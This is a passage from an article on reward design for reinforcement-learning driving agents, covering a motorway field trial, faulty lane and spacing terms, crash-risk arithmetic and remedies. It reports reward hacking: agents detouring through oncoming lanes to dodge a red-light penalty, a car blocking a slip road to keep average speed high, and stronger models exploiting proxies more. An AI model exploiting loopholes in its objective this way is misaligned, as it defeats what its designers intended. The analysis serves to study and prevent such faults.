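The percentages in both tables depend on the recorded drives, the model of human driving and the fuel model. Jang and colleagues used only one or a few recordings for each type of traffic and gave no error ranges in this comparison. Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues trained each set of weights and settings four to eight times, partly because some agents got stuck in local optima, but their table doesn't show how much the results varied between runs.

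### On the road

The test in real traffic gave stronger evidence that the cars behaved as intended than of how much fuel they saved. In August 2021, Lichtlé, Vinitsky and colleagues sent a line of 11 cars along Interstate 24, with the agent controlling four of them. The controller completed three runs safely, and its speeds closely matched those in the simulator. The one controlled car that the paper examines in detail kept a gap of roughly three seconds. Other drivers cut in and out of the line, but the researchers couldn't count all of them and didn't compare different gap limits, so the test confirms that cut-ins happen but doesn't show how many the larger gaps caused.

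The researchers could not measure fuel savings on the road, so they replayed the recorded traffic in the simulator. They estimated that the controlled cars had improved their mileage by 8 per cent, with small gains for the cars behind. Traffic was light that day, so they expect larger savings in heavier congestion, but they call for more tests before drawing conclusions.

The 100-car trial was large enough to study the effect on surrounding traffic, and *Control of multi-agent systems* calls it the largest experiment of its kind on an open motorway at the time. Fuel savings are still hard to establish at that scale. *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* notes that the project's estimates rely heavily on its energy models, which convert recorded speeds and accelerations into fuel use. Even with a perfect model, the researchers would need to know how the same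 traffic would have moved without the controlled cars. Alternating days with the controllers on and off would give a better comparison, and varying the maximum gap between days would show how the limit affects fuel use and throughput.

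## What the cases share, and how such effects are found and prevented

Without the gap limits in the motorway trial, fuel use, another proxy, would have made standing still the best policy. In most of the earlier cases, though, the term for lane position or spacing contributed to the unintended behaviour. The table separates behaviour that researchers saw in trained agents from behaviour inferred only from calculated returns.

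| Agent | Reward term | Unwanted behaviour | Evidence | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rally car | Lane centring | Stays in the middle in bends | Observed | Changed optimum |
| Early city agent of Toromanoff and colleagues | Lane centring | Weaves | Observed | Term too weak |
| Agents trained on Roach's reward | Lane centring and heading, with speed | Stand still | Observed | Local optimum |
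| First CARLA agent | Opposing lane, with refund | Strays into the opposing lane | Observed | Mostly poor learning |
| CIRL | Opposing lane, at every step | Waits behind a parked car | Calculated | Changed optimum |
| Direct-control agents of Bogdoll and colleagues | Leaving the lane | Fail to pass an obstacle | Observed | Probably too little practice |
| Agent of Wang and colleagues | Spacing bonus | Drives slowly | Calculated | Changed optimum |
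| Four-car motorway controller | Maximum gap | Lets a very large gap grow | Observed | Large gaps too rare in training |

Of the three cases where the reward terms changed the best policy, only the rally car's was observed in a trained agent. The evidence that these terms can have this effect is therefore mostly arithmetic. Standing still and weaving are better documented as behaviour, but their causes are inferred.

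### Telling the causes apart

To find the cause, a designer can compare the returns of the unwanted and intended drives, calculated with the reward, discount factor and step length used in training. If the unwanted drive has the higher return, as waiting does under CIRL's reward in the parked-car example, the reward has changed which behaviour is optimal.

If the wanted drive scores well above the unwanted one, the designer also has to check the scores of the drives in between. If these score lower than the unwanted drive, as clumsy driving can under Roach's reward, the unwanted drive is a local optimum. If their scores rise steadily towards the wanted drive's but only by tiny amounts, as they did for the weaving car, the reward term is too weak.

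If the unwanted behaviour becomes more common late in a long training run, the reward is a more likely cause than incomplete learning.

### Step length and discounting

The same discount factor gives very different time horizons when the steps differ in length. Eight of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied in detail used a discount factor of 0.99, but the horizon was 3.3 seconds for the rally car, 10 seconds for Toromanoff and colleagues' agent, 100 seconds for Wang and colleagues' agent, and 200 seconds for a motorway agent with two-second steps.

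Changing only the step length can reverse a ranking. In the parked-car example, CIRL's agent spends three seconds in the opposing lane at −40 points per step and then earns 60 per step. With steps of a tenth of a second and γ = 0.9, passing returns −358. With steps of half a second and the same numbers otherwise, the pass takes only six steps:

−40 · (1 − 0.9⁶)/(1 − 0.9) ≈ −187.

The 54 steps that follow add about 318, so passing returns roughly 130 and scores higher than waiting.

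A designer who makes the steps five times longer has to replace γ with γ⁵, here 0.59, to keep the horizon the same. The reward for each step also has to be five times larger. Otherwise the penalty for a second in the opposing lane falls from 1,000 points to 200, while the penalty for a collision stays at 100. With both changes, waiting scores higher again. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) avoids part of this problem by multiplying its lane-centring term by the step length.

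The spacing bonus showed that rewards given at every step also affect how long the agent drives. A constant reward favours long drives, while a constant penalty favours short ones, even if they end in a crash.

### Comparing drives before training

Knox and colleagues propose eight checks for a reward. Five of them identify faults:

- shaping without an argument that it is safe
- a ranking of drives that people would reject
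- too much tolerance of risk
- loopholes that an agent can learn
- missing outcomes

The other three are warnings: two terms that measure the same outcome, tuning by trial and error, and an incomplete description of the task.

One way to check a reward is to compare the return it gives a car that crashes halfway through a drive with the return it gives a car that stays parked. Of the nine rewards that could be evaluated, seven gave the crash the higher return. The reward of Toromanoff and colleagues gives 599 for the crash and 25 for staying parked. The rally car's reward is also among the seven, although a crash matters less in a video game. The result for Wang and colleagues assumes that the parked car's target speed stays at 60 km/h.

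All seven of these rewards use shaping, unlike the two that ranked the drives correctly, but shaping isn't the whole explanation. The seven add reward for every step or metre of good driving, so half a drive earns far more than a collision subtracts. In Toromanoff and colleagues' reward, the collision penalty equals the reward for a tenth of a second of perfect driving. The other two rewards subtract a little at every step, so a half-finished drive has earned no reward to offset the crash.

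Even those two tolerate a great deal of risk. Knox and colleagues measure this with an indifference point, the share p of successful drives at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

G(parked) = p · G(arrival) + (1 − p) · G(crash).

One of the two rewards, by Isele and colleagues, is for turning at an intersection. It subtracts 0.01 for each 0.2-second step and 10 for a collision, and adds 1 for getting across. Knox and colleagues assume that a turn covers 20 metres and takes four seconds, or 20 steps.

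- Arrival returns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.
- A crash halfway returns −0.1 − 10 = −10.1.
- Waiting until the 20-second time limit returns −1.

If p is the probability of completing a turn without crashing, driving and waiting score equally when −1 = 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p), which gives p = 9.1/10.9 ≈ 0.835. Driving therefore scores higher than waiting even if the car crashes on almost one turn in six. At that rate, the car completes about five turns and half of another for each crash, a distance of about 110 metres.

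The strictest of the nine rewards, for driving through crowds, has an indifference point of about one kilometre per crash. Knox and colleagues roughly estimate that a driver with that crash rate would crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American driver.

### The objection to heavy crash penalties

Human drivers in San Francisco have about one crash per 24,800 km, according to a figure cited in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025). By the same calculation, the collision penalty in the intersection example would have to rise from 10 to about 2.2 million to make the agent indifferent between driving and waiting at that crash rate. The agent would then need to complete about 1.2 million turns per crash before driving scored higher than waiting, so an inexperienced agent would learn to wait.

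Knox and colleagues propose a penalty that grows during training, with the realistic level as the true penalty and the lower one as temporary shaping.

In the intersection example, driving scores higher than waiting as long as the crash penalty stays below about 1.8 divided by the crash rate. The designer could use a penalty of up to about 17 while the agent crashes on one in ten turns, and up to about 179 once it crashes on one in a hundred. When the agent is nearly as safe as a human driver, confirming the crash rate for each further increase would take millions of simulated turns. That is a lot of computation, but it is now feasible with fast simulators.

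### Checking a trained agent

When a trained agent shows a suspicious habit, Knox and colleagues suggest estimating the return of a drive that contains it, then changing the drive as little as possible to remove the habit and estimating the return again. If the return falls, the reward encourages the habit.

When rewards are discounted, two drives should be compared from the point where they begin to differ. For example, with the reward of Toromanoff and colleagues, γ = 0.99 and ten steps per second, a crash one minute into a two-minute drive lowers the return calculated from the start by only about 0.2 out of 100. If the return is calculated from one second before the crash, the difference is about 91.

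Designers should also report the true return separately from the return used in training. In the delivery van example, a curve of the training return alone would look like success as the agent learned to wait, but the true return would settle at 2, well below the 8 for passing. If both returns are low, the agent probably hasn't finished learning.

This requires a true reward with defensible weights. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money, as some public bodies already do for safety. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. But even progress is hard to value. A car that always stops halfway and one that completes half its trips and never starts the others both average 50 per cent progress, but most passengers would much prefer the second.

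The checks also depend on someone thinking of the right pair of drives to compare. Comparing a crash with staying parked, for example, would not reveal that a car weaves. Even with the right pair, the checks can miss a fault if the calculation leaves out discounting, as with CIRL, or if good driving scores only slightly higher than the faulty driving, as with the weaving car.

### Remedies and their costs

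| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Potential-based term | Changed optimum | Cannot make a habit valuable for its own sake |
| Margin without a penalty | Changed optimum, inside the margin | Gives no guidance inside the margin |
| Shaping that fades out | Changed optimum | Needs a schedule and time to unlearn habits |
| Multiplicative penalties | Local optimum at a standstill | May need larger batches and more data |
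| Weights as inputs | Weights that are hard to choose in advance | Needs far more training |

Potential-based shaping has the strongest guarantee. A margin suits designers who want the car to stay roughly in the middle of the lane, but the margin variant did worst in training among the rally car's three centring rewards. CaRL's multiplicative penalties did better than Roach's reward only when training used larger batches.

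Fading out a reward term doesn't change the final optimum, but the agent may have trouble reaching it. If the lane-centring weight in the van example falls steadily to zero, passing becomes the better policy a third of the way through the fade. By then the agent may always wait, and so get no practice at passing. The designer has to keep the agent exploring and continue training after the term is gone.

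None of these remedies helps much when a term is too weak. The reward then needs a more direct measure of the fault, such as the heading term that Toromanoff and colleagues added.

### Reward weights as inputs

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained a driving policy by self-play, in which every simulated vehicle uses the same network and all of them learn together. The reward has terms for reaching goals, avoiding collisions, and staying centred in the lane and aligned with it, as well as penalties for running red lights or stop signs and for harsh movements. Each simulated driver receives its own random weights for these terms, and the network gets the weights as part of its input.

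The network therefore learns many driving styles. Some drivers are cautious, others tend to run red lights, and a rare few drive against traffic. After training, a designer can change the style by changing the inputs. In principle, the designer can then test, without a new training run, whether a high lane-centring weight stops a car from passing an obstacle.

The policy drove 1.6 billion km in training, which took just under ten days on one machine with eight graphics cards. It scored higher than the previous best systems on three benchmarks without training on any of them. With less noise in the simulation and weights that favoured safety, it averaged more than 3 million km between incidents, though all the other drivers were copies of the same policy. It also left its lane when that was useful. In test scenes, it overtook a stopped vehicle, and it briefly entered the oncoming lane to avoid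 a tailgater. These results are for the whole system and don't show how much the weight inputs contributed.

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tested the inputs more directly. They built a similar system on a map of Tartu in Estonia, with this lane-centring term:

r = C · (−x + 0.05 · e^(0.5 − x)), with x = |s − B|.

Here, s is the car's sideways position in metres from the lane centre, and B is a preferred offset of up to 0.3 metres to either side. The weight C ranges from 0.000025 to 0.0025. The term is slightly positive within about 8 centimetres of the preferred line and negative beyond that. It applies only while the car points within 60 degrees of the lane's direction.

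Reaching a waypoint earns a reward of 0.25, and waypoints are about five seconds apart. Driving one metre from the preferred line for those five seconds incurs a penalty of about 0.001 at the lowest weight and 0.12 at the highest. Even at the highest weight, the penalty is only about half the waypoint reward, so the car still gains by driving on. A car parked in the ideal position earns about a twentieth as much as one that drives well.

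In the last tenth of training, the cars' actual positions clustered closely around B, except near the right-hand limit, where the road edge probably left too little room. The collision weight also clearly changed how the agents drove. In 49 per cent of collisions, at least one of the two cars had a weight below 0.1, compared with 19 per cent expected by chance.

The reward terms for lane centring, vehicle spacing and avoiding the opposing lane did not make up for a badly written red-light penalty. The penalty applied only when a car crossed the stop line, which covered only the lane entering the intersection, so some cars drove around the line through the oncoming lane. Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 red-light violations and attributed about 16 per cent to this behaviour. Most of the others came from a mismatch between their red-light rule and the CARLA simulator's.

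The published weights suggest why the detour was worthwhile. In the tests, crossing the line at a red light carried a penalty of 1 point. If the alignment term measures the angle to the lane the car is in, facing the wrong way carried a penalty of about 0.025 per step, so a detour of less than four seconds lost fewer points than crossing the line. A higher red-light weight would only have increased the detour's advantage. A higher alignment weight would have discouraged the detour but also increased the penalty for passing a parked car. Sisask and colleagues instead propose a further penalty for driving through the intersection while the light is red.

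Their agents scored about 30 on CARLA's original leaderboard routes, compared with 93 for those of Cusumano-Towner and colleagues. But the lower-scoring agents had networks a tenth of the size and were trained on much less driving and on no CARLA maps, so the gap is weak evidence about the effect of using reward weights as inputs.

Designers still have to choose which weights the agent sees. *Pictura* (2026), another self-play system, randomises most of its weights but keeps those for speed and elapsed time fixed. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) points out that the design effort shifts from shaping the reward to choosing the distribution of weights.

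Some driving rules are hard to express as a reward term. Sisask and colleagues have no general method for deciding whether a car has yielded at a stop line, and suggest adding human driving data. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports that 30 minutes of such data cut the rate of at-fault collisions with rule-based traffic from 28.9 to 16.8 per cent for agents trained on 100 maps. Three hours of data cut it only to 21.8 per cent. These figures measure safety and do not show whether agents weave or refuse to pass.

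### Stronger optimisation

If a reward's optimum is no longer the intended policy, a more capable agent should follow the wrong policy more closely. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, provided early evidence for this. They trained agents on nine faulty proxy rewards in four environments, including a traffic simulation, and scored them with a separate true reward. The true reward dropped in five of the nine cases. In four, behaviour changed abruptly as model capacity increased, so tests on smaller models might have given no warning.

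"The Effects of Reward Misspecification" distinguishes three kinds of fault in proxy rewards, all of which also occur in the driving rewards. A proxy can give the right outcomes the wrong weights, as CIRL's reward does by penalising a second in the opposing lane ten times as heavily as a collision. It can measure something other than the outcome people want, as lane centring does. Or it can measure the outcome in only some of the situations that matter, like a red-light penalty that covers only one lane.

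Rewarding a proxy instead of the true aim can cause a standstill even without a lane or spacing term. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes simulated cars joining a motorway, where the proxy was the average speed of all vehicles and the true aim was short journeys. A car controlled by the learned policy stopped permanently on the slip road and blocked the cars behind it. This kept the average speed high because traffic on the motorway flowed quickly, but the waiting cars never finished their journeys.

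In a later test by Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, cars had to merge from several lanes into one. After 100 million training samples they left their lanes and crashed, after 10 billion they merged unreliably, and after 100 billion they all got through, as would be expected if the early failures came from incomplete learning. Because the reward weights varied from driver to driver, the experiment did not test how more training affects driving under a single faulty reward.

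*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* comes closer to such a test. It compares a simple reward for reaching the goal, avoiding collisions and staying on the road with one that adds shaping for comfort and lane alignment, over 100 billion steps. More training did not close the gap between the agent's collision rate among copies of itself and its rate among cars with a different driving model. But the comparison measured at-fault collisions, so an agent that waited behind every obstacle would have looked safe.

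The results from Sisask and colleagues' two networks are a weaker hint. On one CARLA benchmark, the first network completed 67 per cent of its routes and the second 36 per cent, but the first also had a much higher rate of red-light violations, 2.82 against 0.18. This is consistent with a more capable agent exploiting a flawed penalty. However, most of the violations they inspected for the first network came from the mismatch with CARLA's rule, and the second network was blocked far more often.
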